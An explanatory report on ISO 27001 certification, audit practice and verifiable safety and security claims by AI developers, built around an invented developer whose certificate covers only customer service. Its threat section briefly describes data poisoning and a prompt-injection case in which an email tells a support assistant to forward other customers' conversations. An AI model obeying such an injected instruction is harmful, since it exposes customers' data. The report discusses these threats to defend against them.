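# Certification and verifiable claims for AI developers: ISO 27001, AI management standards and independent audits

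## Why outsiders cannot easily check what AI developers say

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make public statements about how safe their systems are and how well they guard their secrets, but customers, governments and the public can check few of these statements themselves. Two approaches are meant to narrow that gap. One is certification against information-security standards, above all ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO 27001). An independent firm examines how an organisation manages information security and issues a certificate if the organisation meets the requirements. The other is a programme for AI developers that a group of researchers set out in 2020. Under it, developers state their claims precisely enough that evidence could show them false, and then produce the evidence.

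### What a developer knows and what outsiders see

A developer knows which data it trained a model on, which tests the model failed, and which staff can log in to which machines. It also holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Outsiders get the finished product and what the company chooses to publish. Most outside assessments of frontier AI developers (companies whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art) rest on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A reader can rarely tell from such material the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

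Academics at Stanford and other universities have measured how much developers publish. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, down 17 points from a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The drop in the mean overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team made several indicators stricter in 2025 and added four companies that all scored below the mean. But some developers did publish less. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

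A high score would not show that a company's statements are true either, since the index gives points for disclosing information and a company can disclose something untrue. Developers also cannot publish everything. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the report that started the second line of work, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) accept that developers have good reasons to protect commercial secrets, personal information and systems that others could misuse, but object to developers using these reasons to evade scrutiny. A full public description of how a company guards its model weights would also help a thief. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They also use some systems only in-house, and outsiders can learn little about those by testing public products.

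The facts outsiders need to check a developer's claims are often ones the developer has reason to keep secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings between AI companies and outside evaluators told Reuters in October 2026 that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two other people said that Anthropic and OpenAI had, as recently as 5 October, sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over a report's full text. On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publish without a veto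 and allow Anthropic to demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand. Neely (2026) points out in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

People with no stake in a company's claims usually lack the access needed to check them, while its own staff have access but also a stake in the answer. An independent audit is meant to solve this by letting an outsider see confidential material under agreed restrictions and publish a conclusion that others can rely on without seeing the material. Companies already do this with financial auditors and with the testers they hire to break into their networks. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. It gave METR non-public material to review the argument, and METR's *Review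 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A weak argument for low risk does not prove that the risk is high, but readers with only Anthropic's report would have had much less information for judging the argument.

### The vocabulary of checking

People in the AI field use "audit" and "certified" loosely. *Conformity assessment* (2020) gives both words fixed meanings in standards work. It is the official vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two bodies that write international standards.

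A standard here means a published document that states requirements. An audit is a process of gathering information about something, such as a management system or a product, and evaluating it objectively to find out how far it meets requirements that existed before the audit started. Much of what AI companies and journalists call auditing may not meet this definition, because Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves.

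In certification, an independent body reviews the findings of an audit, decides that the organisation has shown that it meets the requirements, and issues a certificate. The certificate's scope is the part of the organisation it covers. Certification provides assurance, meaning confidence for people who did not carry out the check themselves, but ISO/IEC notes that this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee. The firm that audits the organisation and issues the certificate is called a certification body. As ISO's *Conformity assessment* web page explains, ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, despite the common phrase "ISO certified".

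Certification bodies also need checking. Accreditation is a formal statement, usually by a national accreditation body such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global ACI, has brought together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. One of its two predecessors, the International Accreditation Forum, explained in *What is certification?* (2021) that accreditation is voluntary in most countries. A firm can therefore issue certificates without it, so a customer has good reason to ask who accredited the issuer.

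ISO/IEC classifies checks by who does them. When a company checks itself, the check is first-party and the resulting statement is called a declaration. An audit by a consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is also first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the result, such as a bank that sends its own security staff to inspect a developer before buying access to a model. Regulators who act for consumers are also second parties. A third party is independent of the company and has no user's interest in what it checks, and only its statement counts as certification.

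In this vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means objectivity about the outcome. The distinction matters because a certification body or auditor can be formally independent of a company and still depend on its fees. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2026 that AI auditors disclose their financial relationships, and called for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

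AI developers still do most of the checking of their own systems. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the testing remained inside these companies, even as they called for independent assessment.

### Where the two lines of work come from

ISO 27001 began as a British document. In 1992 a working party of the UK's Department of Trade and Industry and leading private companies started to write down good practice in information security. BSI, the British national standards body, published the result, *Information security management*, as BS 7799 on 15 February 1995. It was an advisory code of practice. Organisations that followed it could invite independent inspectors, but O'Reilly's *ISO 27001* recounts that UKAS had no accreditation scheme for it at first, so formal certification was impossible. A substitute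 scheme, c:cure, became available in April 1997.

ISO 27001 grew out of BS 7799-2, the part of BS 7799 that stated requirements an auditor could check. Accredited certification dates from 1999. BSI submitted BS 7799-2 to ISO in the early 2000s, and ISO and IEC published ISO 27001 in 2005, with revised editions in 2013 and 2022. According to *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (Humphries, 2024), certification bodies had issued certificates to over 500,000 organisations in more than 91 countries by 2024. Humphries led the ISO group responsible for the standard and was writing for BSI, which sells it, so the figure comes from an interested source. It also includes organisations whose certificates have since lapsed. Even so, few other schemes for checking security have a comparable reach.

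The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), has 19 pages of requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage the security of its information. The requirements are generic, so the same ones apply to a dental practice and a frontier AI developer.

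The second line of work started with a complaint about ethics principles. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published principles for responsible development. A 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues objected that these principles were not binding, that it was often unclear what actions followed from them, and that outsiders were "often ill-equipped" to judge whether a developer lived up to them. Critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". The report compares the situation with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions behind its safety claims, rather than because of its publicity.

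*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, grew out of a workshop in San Francisco a year earlier, where 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society discussed trust in AI development. During writing and review, its subject narrowed from trust in general to verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence and arguments. Its 59 authors included employees of OpenAI and Google, so part of the complaint came from inside the industry. The report makes ten recommendations. The first is a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party auditing of AI systems, and others concern records of how developers build a system, rewards for people who find flaws, and security features in AI chips. The report does not treat checking claims as sufficient. It says that some important claims cannot be verified,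 and that governments and standards organisations still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

The 2020 report borrows some ideas from information security, but it mentions ISO only in passing, as one of several forums where developers could exchange information. ISO 27001 is written for organisations in general. Both raise the question of what a third party can vouch for. ISO 27001 has an established trade of auditors and accreditation bodies, whose findings concern how an organisation manages security. The claims in the 2020 report are much closer to what people want to know about AI, but the report acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems.

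### An invented developer and its claim

From here on, this report uses an invented AI developer with 600 staff as its test case. The company's ISO 27001 certificate covers only the 250 staff who run customer service. It does not cover the research staff or the training cluster, the linked machines on which the company trains its models. The company publicly claims that "nobody outside a named group of 20 staff can copy the weights of our best model".

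The claim is currently a first-party declaration. A large customer could send its own people to investigate it, but they would probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the next customer would have to start from scratch. The certification body is a third party, but its certificate covers 250 people in customer service and leaves out the other 350, along with the machines that produce the weights. Someone who sees the certificate next to the claim on the company's website could easily think it supports the claim.

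The claim is also stronger than it looks, because "nobody" includes the 580 other employees, any contractors, any outside technicians who maintain the machines, and any intruder who gets into the network. To believe it, an outsider would need to know where every copy of the weights is, including the backups, who can reach each copy, and how the company would notice if someone else reached one. The company knows at least some of this and has published none of it.

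## How an organisation gets an ISO 27001 certificate

To get the certificate covering its 250 customer service staff, the invented developer first had to build an information security management system (ISMS) that met the requirements of ISO 27001, then hire a certification body to audit it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, and an organisation cannot claim conformity if it leaves any of them out. But the organisation decides which part of its work the ISMS covers, how much risk to accept and which security measures to use.

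### Building the management system

Under Clause 4, which covers scope, the organisation identifies the internal and external issues that affect its information security. It also identifies interested parties, such as customers and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the ISMS will address. It then sets and documents the boundary of the ISMS, taking account of where its work depends on other organisations. A management system can cover a whole organisation or only some of its functions, according to ISO/IEC 27006-1, the standard for bodies that certify an ISMS (ISO/IEC, 2024). The invented developer could therefore draw the boundary around customer service. If its support staff keep customers' conversations on an outside company's cloud servers, it has to consider that dependency.

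Under clause 5, top management must adopt an information security policy, provide resources and assign responsibility for the ISMS. Someone must report to top management on how well the system performs. Managers must also build the requirements into the organisation's ordinary processes, so giving the security department a set of written rules is not enough to meet clause 5.

Clause 6 requires a risk assessment, on which most of the later work depends. The organisation defines an assessment method, which must give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. It then looks for risks to the confidentiality of the information in scope (only authorised people can see it), its integrity (it is accurate and complete) and its availability (the people who need it can get it). Each risk has an owner who is accountable for managing it. The organisation estimates how bad the consequences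 would be and how likely they are, works out a level of risk, and compares that level with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Suppose the invented developer scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. ISO 27001 does not prescribe a scale, so the company chose this one. It has decided to accept any risk that scores 8 or less. One risk is that a thief obtains a support agent's password and downloads customers' conversations. The company gives this risk a likelihood of 4 and a consequence of 3, for a score of 12, so it has to act. It requires agents to enter a code from their phones as well as a password, and lowers its estimate of the likelihood to 2. The score falls to 6, and the owner of the risk formally accepts what remains.

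Adding a login step reduces the likelihood of harm. ISO/IEC recognises other ways to treat a risk, including stopping the activity that causes it, sharing it through a contract or insurance, and retaining it "by informed choice".

If the developer had set its limit at 12 instead of 8, it could have accepted the password risk without doing anything about it and still met the requirement to have criteria and apply them. ISO 27001 sets no maximum level of risk. Its introduction describes the standard as a basis for judging whether an organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements". Two companies can therefore both be certified while accepting very different levels of risk.

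Laws and contracts can limit an organisation's choices by obliging it to protect certain information, and auditors examine how it made those choices. The Hong Kong Accreditation Service (HKAS) accredits certification bodies there, and its *Management System Checklist* (2025) requires them to confirm that a client's risk assessment procedures are sound and that the level of risk it accepts fits its business objectives. But the client also chooses those objectives, so an AI developer in a hurry to release a model might accept a risk that its customers or the public would not.

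Clauses 7 and 8 cover the resources for the ISMS and its day-to-day operation. People whose work affects security must be competent, and the organisation must keep evidence of their competence. Everyone who works under its control must know the security policy and the consequences of not complying with the ISMS. The organisation carries out its plans, repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals, and controls what it buys from outside. The 2013 edition required it to control only outsourced processes. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* shows that the 2022 edition extends this duty to outside products and services relevant to the ISMS.

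Clause 9 requires the organisation to check its own work. The organisation measures how well its security performs, using methods that should give comparable and reproducible results. Internal auditors check whether the ISMS meets ISO 27001 and the organisation's own rules, and report to management. They must be objective and impartial, but their audit is still a first-party check. Top management then reviews the audit results and the progress of risk treatment, and decides what to change.

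A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. Clause 10 requires the organisation to correct nonconformities, deal with their causes and keep a record of what it did. If the developer's internal auditor finds that a former support agent can still log in, the developer has to close the account, find out why nobody closed it when the agent left, and check whether other former staff have working accounts.

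### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a lock, a rule or the extra login step in the example. Organisations can design their own controls or take them from any source. They must then compare their chosen controls with Annex A, a list of 93 controls at the back of ISO 27001, to check that they have not overlooked a necessary one. ISO/IEC used to describe Annex A as a comprehensive list, but in the 2022 edition it describes the annex as a list of "possible information security controls" and notes that organisations can add others.

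The controls fall into four themes:

| Theme | Controls | Examples | New in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | access rights, supplier agreements, response to incidents | threat intelligence, use of cloud services, readiness of IT for business continuity |
| People | 8 | background screening, confidentiality agreements, remote working | none |
| Physical | 14 | entry to buildings, disposal of equipment | physical security monitoring |
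| Technological | 34 | backups, logging, cryptography | configuration management, information deletion, data masking, data leakage prevention, monitoring activities, web filtering, secure coding |

The 2013 edition had 114 controls. ISO/IEC merged 56 of them into 24, kept the other 58, often with new wording, and added the 11 new ones in the table. The 2022 list is shorter because of the mergers. According to ANSI, certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the 2022 edition, so a current certificate should refer to that edition.

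The controls are general. For example, Annex A requires organisations to restrict and manage privileged access rights, the special powers that system administrators and similar staff hold, but it does not set a maximum number of people who may have them. A company that gives these rights to 20 people and one that gives them to 200 could both satisfy the control if each can justify the number from its risk assessment.

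The organisation records its choices in a document called the Statement of Applicability. This document must contain four things:

- the controls that the organisation considers necessary
- the reason for including each one
- whether the organisation has implemented it
- the reason for excluding any Annex A control.

For example, the invented developer's customer service department might include background screening because support agents can read customers' messages, and exclude secure coding because the department writes no software. If the department later hired programmers to build its own support tools, its reason for excluding secure coding would no longer hold.

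HKAS does not allow a client to exclude a control if doing so would weaken its ability to meet the security requirements that come from its risk assessment or from the law. The client carries out that risk assessment itself, so the limit still depends on the client's own judgement. An organisation may also replace Annex A controls with equivalents of its own. Under ISO/IEC 27006-1, it can even obtain a certificate without using any of the 93 controls in the form Annex A gives them. This is probably rare, since most organisations have little reason to rewrite the whole list, but it means an outsider cannot tell from the certificate alone which controls a company uses.

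The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability that the auditors examined, so a customer can ask for that version and compare the two documents. ISO 27001 does not require the organisation to publish the statement, and it may refuse the request or require a confidentiality agreement first.

Finally, the organisation writes a plan for implementing the controls. The risk owners must approve this plan and accept the risks that will remain. An auditor can later ask an owner about that decision, which makes it harder for a company to claim that nobody knew about a risk.

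### The certification audit

The certification body first reviews the application and chooses auditors who understand the client's business. It must be independent of whoever carries out the client's internal ISMS audits, or it could be judging its own work.

The client also has to report in advance any ISMS records that it cannot show to the auditors because they are confidential. The certification body then decides whether it can audit the system properly without them. If it cannot, HKAS expects it to tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. This rule affects AI developers in particular because they have more confidential information than most clients. A developer can limit who sees its records and how, but a certification body that applies the rule strictly will not certify a system without seeing its essential records.

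The initial audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors study the scope, policy, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability to understand how the client designed its ISMS and whether the client is ready for stage 2. The certification body reviews their report before going ahead. HKAS expects the client to resolve the problems found in stage 1 before stage 2 starts, and advises against holding the stages back to back because the client usually needs time to do this.

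In stage 2, the auditors check whether the client follows its own policies and procedures, whether it has implemented the controls it claims to have, and whether these controls are effective as a whole. The 2007 edition of the standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC (2007), rates an auditor's own observation as the best evidence, such as seeing that a door is locked. Auditors can also examine records, interview staff and test controls directly, for instance by attempting a task that a control is supposed to prevent. Its guidance suggests restoring data from a backup to check that it works, and comparing the access staff have with the access they were authorised to have. The details of this guidance are out of date, but the 2024 edition has a similar annex that follows the current list of controls.

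Auditors do not have time to check everything, so they work by sampling. Suppose that the developer's support system has 250 user accounts and that five of them have access nobody approved. If the auditors pick 15 accounts at random, the probability that they miss all five is

(235/250) × (234/249) × (233/248) × (232/247) × (231/246) ≈ 0.73.

They would therefore find nothing wrong in about 73 audits out of 100. If only one account were wrong, they would miss it 94% of the time. Real auditors can do better by choosing the accounts most likely to be wrong, such as those of administrators and people who recently left. But sampling is much better at finding widespread failures than isolated ones. A single exception would make the developer's claim about its model weights false, so such a sample would be weak evidence for the claim, even in an audit that covered the research staff.

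A client with several sites can also ask the certification body to visit only some of them if all the sites are under one centrally managed ISMS. The certification body must choose a representative, partly random sample and visit every site with significant risks before it issues the certificate. If the auditors find a nonconformity at one site, the client must apply the corrective action procedure at every site.

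Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. The auditors would probably record a major nonconformity if the developer had never carried out an internal audit, and might record a minor one if two accounts in a sample of 15 lacked a signed approval. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can add up to a major one, because together they may show that the system itself has failed.

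Before it can recommend certification, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan for dealing with it. A newly certified organisation may therefore still have known weaknesses. These are listed in the audit report, which normally goes to the client and not to the public, but not on the certificate.

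The auditors recommend whether to certify the client, but someone who did not take part in the audit makes the decision. HKAS also requires evidence that the client has working arrangements for internal audits and management reviews and will maintain them, so a company cannot get a certificate as soon as it has written its documents.

A certificate lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year, except in the year of renewal, and the first must take place within 12 months of the decision to certify. Each time, the auditors look at whether the ISMS is achieving the objectives of the client's security policy, at changes to the controls and the Statement of Applicability, and at what the client has done about earlier nonconformities. They also test some of the controls, following a programme that spreads the work over several visits.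 To renew the certificate, the client needs a recertification audit before it expires. This audit is shorter than the initial one but examines the whole system again.

Surveillance audits give customers some protection against a company that abandons its ISMS once it has a certificate. But up to a year can pass between visits, long enough for a company to reorganise its teams and replace many of its computers. The company has to manage such changes itself, and the auditors examine them later.

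### How many days the audit takes

Certification bodies must calculate the length of an audit using an annex to ISO/IEC 27006-1. The calculation starts from the number of people who work within the scope of the ISMS, including temporary staff and subcontractors. Audit length is measured in auditor days, where one auditor day is one auditor working for one full day.

The 2007 edition gives 14 auditor days for 176 to 275 people and 16.5 days for 426 to 625. These figures cover stages 1 and 2 together, including planning and writing the report. The chart seems to have changed little since then. *Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, a web page by the consultancy IT Governance, reproduces the same figures from the 2015 edition. European Accreditation is the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, and an example for the 2024 edition in its *Question 48.5* (2024) uses 13 days for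 150 people and 10 days for 50, which also match the 2007 chart. The annex was only guidance in 2007, but ISO/IEC has since made it binding.

For the invented developer, the initial audit would therefore take about 14 auditor days with 250 staff in scope and 16.5 with all 600. Under the 2007 edition, surveillance should take about a third of the initial audit time each year, and recertification about two thirds. Auditors should normally be on site for at least 70% of the time given in the chart.

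| Auditor days | 250 staff in scope | 600 staff in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Initial audit | 14 | 16.5 |
| Minimum on site (70%) | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Surveillance, per year (about 1/3) | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Recertification (about 2/3) | 9.3 | 11 |

A yearly visit thus repeats about a third of the initial work. Adding the other 350 staff and the training cluster would more than double the headcount but lengthen the initial audit by only 2.5 days, or 18%. With eight-hour days, the auditors would have about 27 minutes per person for customer service alone and 13 for the whole company, including planning and writing time. The chart makes sense for a management system because most policies and procedures are the same however many people follow them. It makes less sense if the additional people do work quite different from customer service, as the researchers do.

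Certification bodies therefore have to adjust the figure. ISO/IEC's reasons for adding time in 2007 included complex processes, many unique activities, strict regulation and several buildings. Most of these would apply to an AI developer's research operation, so the real figure for all 600 staff would probably be higher than 16.5 days. The reasons for cutting time included a client that already held another certificate and a large share of staff doing the same simple tasks. According to European Accreditation's *Question 36.8 Audit time for ISO/IEC 27006* (2018), certification bodies should also read the chart's figures as a continuum, without a sudden jump from one band to the next. Reading them this way would change the developer's results by less than a day.

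The 2024 edition added a more precise rule for staff who do identical work. A certification body may reduce the headcount of such a group to as low as its square root, but must take into account the risk of the work. Suppose that 196 of the 250 customer service staff answer routine questions in the same way. The certification body could count them as 14 people, the square root of 196. Adding the other 54 would give an effective headcount of 68, for which the chart gives 11 days. If the scope also included the other 350 staff, all counted in full, the effective headcount would be 418 and the audit would take 15 days. Extending the certificate to the whole company would then add four days instead of 2.5.

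Certification bodies compete for clients and might be tempted to use this rule generously. European Accreditation limits its use in *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024), noting that a certification body must document its criteria and consider the risks. It also quotes earlier advice to apply such large reductions only to simple, repetitive work that has a limited effect on the management system. Support agents who can open any customer's conversations probably would not qualify.

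IT Governance estimates that certification bodies charge between €400 and €1,250 a day. At those rates, the developer's initial audit would cost roughly €5,600 to €17,500 if it covered only customer service, and €6,600 to €20,600 if it covered the whole company. The fee is therefore unlikely to stop a company with 600 staff from certifying its research division. The company would probably have to spend much more on bringing the division and the training cluster up to the requirements.

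### Who checks the certification bodies

Two standards apply to certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify any kind of management system, including systems for quality or environmental protection. ISO/IEC 27006-1 adds requirements for bodies that certify an ISMS. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS and its American counterpart, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), assess certification bodies against both.

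Much of the additional standard is about competence. Every auditor must know all the requirements of ISO 27001 and have practical experience in information technology and security. To qualify, a trainee must work under supervision on at least one initial or recertification audit and one surveillance audit, and spend at least 10 days on site. A team leader must have taken part in all stages of at least three ISMS audits. The team as a whole must know the Annex A controls, the client's technology and the risks in its line of business, and can bring in a technical expert to fill gaps. An AI developer's audit team might need someone who understands training clusters, but the standard leaves the certification body to decide what expertise each client requires. The Chartered Quality Institute, a professional body whose members include auditors, points out in *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving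 confidence in certification* that the competence rules also apply to the staff who review applications and decide on certificates.

Accreditation bodies can suspend or withdraw a certification body's accreditation if it doesn't meet their requirements. When ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 27006-1 in March 2024, UKAS told the certification bodies it accredits to compare their procedures with the new text clause by clause and submit a plan for adopting it. UKAS's *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) set a deadline of 31 July 2025. A body that missed it would face suspension for up to six months, and would then lose its accreditation for ISMS certification if it still had not met the requirements. IAF set a worldwide deadline of 31 March 2026 for accreditation and certification bodies.

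Accreditation also lets a customer in Japan, for example, rely on a certificate from a British certification body without knowing much about that body. Accreditation bodies have signed an agreement to treat each other's work as equivalent, so a certificate from a certification body that any of them has accredited can be recognised worldwide (IAF, *Determination of Audit Time of Quality, Environmental, and Occupational Health & Safety*, 2023).

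An accreditation body assesses how a certification body works and may watch some of its audits, but does not repeat the audit of every client. HKAS requires certification bodies to evaluate each of their auditors on site at least once every three years, so an auditor may complete many audits between evaluations. Accreditation is good reason to think that a certification body has competent staff and follows the rules, but a careless audit can still go unnoticed.

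### SOC 2 reports

Many American companies show their customers a SOC 2 report instead of an ISO 27001 certificate, or as well as one. An independent accounting firm issues the report under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm examines a service company's controls against the institute's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. In a Type I report, the firm gives its opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the firm's tests and their results. Readers of a Type II report can therefore see which controls failed, which they can't learn from an ISO 27001 certificate. The report is intended for the company,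 its customers and others who know enough about the service to understand it, and companies usually ask for a confidentiality agreement before they share it. As with ISO 27001, the company decides which of its systems the report covers, so the invented developer could obtain a clean Type II report on customer service without the accounting firm looking at the machines that hold its model weights.

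## Applying ISO 27001 to model weights, training data and prompts

Annex A contains no control written specifically for AI, so a developer that wants its ISMS to protect its models has to adapt the general requirements. It lists its AI assets alongside assets such as laptops and customer records, works out what could go wrong with each one, and picks controls from Annex A or elsewhere.

### What goes in the inventory

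One Annex A control is an inventory of information and other assets, with an owner for each. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also requires AI developers to keep an inventory, and adds that it must show how the assets depend on each other. ETSI is a European standards organisation best known for its work on telecommunications. An AI developer would need to list at least these assets:

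| Asset | What it is | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | the numbers that make up the finished model | someone copies or secretly alters them |
| Checkpoints | copies of the weights that the developer saves during training | someone copies a version nobody is watching |
| Training data | the text, images and other material the model learns from | someone tampers with it, or personal data leaks |
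| Training code | the programs that prepare the data and run the training | a competitor learns the methods, or an intruder changes them |
| System prompts | standing instructions the model receives before a user's message | someone changes the model's behaviour without approval |
| Customer prompts | whatever customers type or upload | confidential material leaks |
| Evaluation results | records of what the model can do and where it fails | someone hides a bad result, or an attacker learns the weak points |

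Checkpoints need their own entry in the asset inventory because one from the last days of training may be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. Suppose a developer saves one checkpoint a day during a 90-day training run and backs each one up once. It then has 180 copies to protect, and restricting the final model to 20 staff achieves little if other people can open the last few checkpoints.

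In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organisation RAND said that a thief could reach a model through less secure extra copies. It advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. But in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

A model trained on customers' prompts might later repeat parts of them to other people. The asset inventory's entry for customer prompts should therefore also list every model trained on them.

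Some valuable knowledge cannot be listed in an inventory. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can give away some of these in a short conversation. The developer can list the documents and classify them as secret, but it would have to rely on screening, confidentiality agreements and training to protect what its staff remember.

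### What existing controls do against four threats

Weight theft is the threat Annex A handles best, because much of it is ordinary burglary and hacking. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting out-of-date software, bribing an employee and breaking in with weapons. Annex A has controls for managing software vulnerabilities, authenticating users, screening staff, securing buildings, checking suppliers, encrypting data, logging activity and separating networks.

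But these controls leave the developer to decide how strong each measure should be. An entry control that keeps strangers out would not stop an employee from plugging in a doctored USB cable, and RAND found one on sale for $180 that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Encrypting stored weights does not normally protect them while chips are using them, because protecting weights in use requires special hardware. Theft is also permanent. Once thieves have the weights, they need only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model without the developer's restrictions. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a US cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words).

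Poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set to damage the model or change its behaviour. Annex A's controls on access, malware and changes can protect data once the developer has it, but they offer much less protection against data that was already harmful when it arrived. An attacker can post text on a public website and wait for the developer to collect it, without breaking into the developer's systems.

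ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, and requires them to document where public data came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If the invented developer later learned that an attacker had controlled a website for one week in March, it could check this record to see whether it had collected any pages that week. The record would not show how those pages had affected the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for frontier developers, would require them to hold all outside data in a separate area until both software and people had checked it. It adds that reliable detection is still an unsolved research problem and that current methods are not good enough against sophisticated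 attackers.

Attackers can also extract information by asking the model questions. They might use its answers to reconstruct part of the model, train an imitation, or work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. Annex A's controls on access and monitoring help a little, but the attacker may be a paying customer using the service in the normal way.

ETSI requires developers to protect the interface through which customers reach a model, and gives rate limits as an example. Suppose an attacker needs 10 million answers to build a useful imitation of the model, and the developer limits each account to 100,000 questions a day. One account would take 100 days, but 50 accounts would take two. The limit works only if the developer notices that the accounts belong to the same attacker. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, testing whether a model's answers reveal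 non-public details of the model or its training data.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. A customer could send the invented developer's support assistant an email with a line telling it to forward the last ten customers' conversations to an outside address. This threat is already within the scope of the company's certificate, because the support staff use the assistant.

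Annex A's controls on application security, testing and access rights can limit the damage from an injected instruction. The developer could let the assistant read only the conversation it is answering and stop it from writing to new addresses. The assistant might still follow the instruction, but it would have no other conversations to send. ETSI similarly requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. None of the general controls makes the model reliably distinguish an instruction from text it is supposed to process.

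### One line of the risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, their scores and their treatment. The illustrative scores below use the invented developer's scale (likelihood times consequence, with a limit of 8). They are for theft of weights, first under the current scope and then under a scope that includes the research staff and the training cluster.

| | Customer service only | Research and training cluster included |
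|---|---|---|
| Risk | an intruder uses a support agent's account to reach the cluster and copy the weights | an intruder or employee copies the weights from the cluster or a backup |
| Before treatment | 2 × 5 = 10 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Treatment | close the network route from the support system to the cluster | keep all copies in one store, issue hardware security keys, require a second person's approval for copying, raise an alarm on large transfers |
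| After treatment | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Result | within the limit | above the limit |

Under the current scope, the company closes one network route, the risk score drops to 5 and the risk owner accepts the remaining risk. An auditor could confirm that the route is closed and would have no reason to look further into how the company protects its weights.

With the cluster in scope, the company does much more, but its risk score is still above its own limit of 8. The consequence stays at 5 because the company cannot get a stolen copy back, so only a likelihood of 1 would bring the score within the limit.

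The company could do this by capping the rate at which data can leave the cluster. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take 231 days, which gives the company far more time to notice. But the machines that serve customers also have to send out text, and a service that sent 100,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, would need six times that rate. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought a developer could impose them without much effect on legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. A cap is less disruptive on a cluster used only for training, so the company would need other protection for the copies that serve customers.

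The company could also leave the score at 10. If its written criteria allow exceptions, the risk owner could accept the risk, or managers could raise the limit. The company could keep its certificate in either case. ETSI similarly lets companies that deploy AI systems apply controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance".

The Statement of Applicability would change along with the register. These are some of the entries that bear on the weights, with the numbers of the Annex A controls:

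| Control | Customer service only | Research and training cluster included |
|---|---|---|
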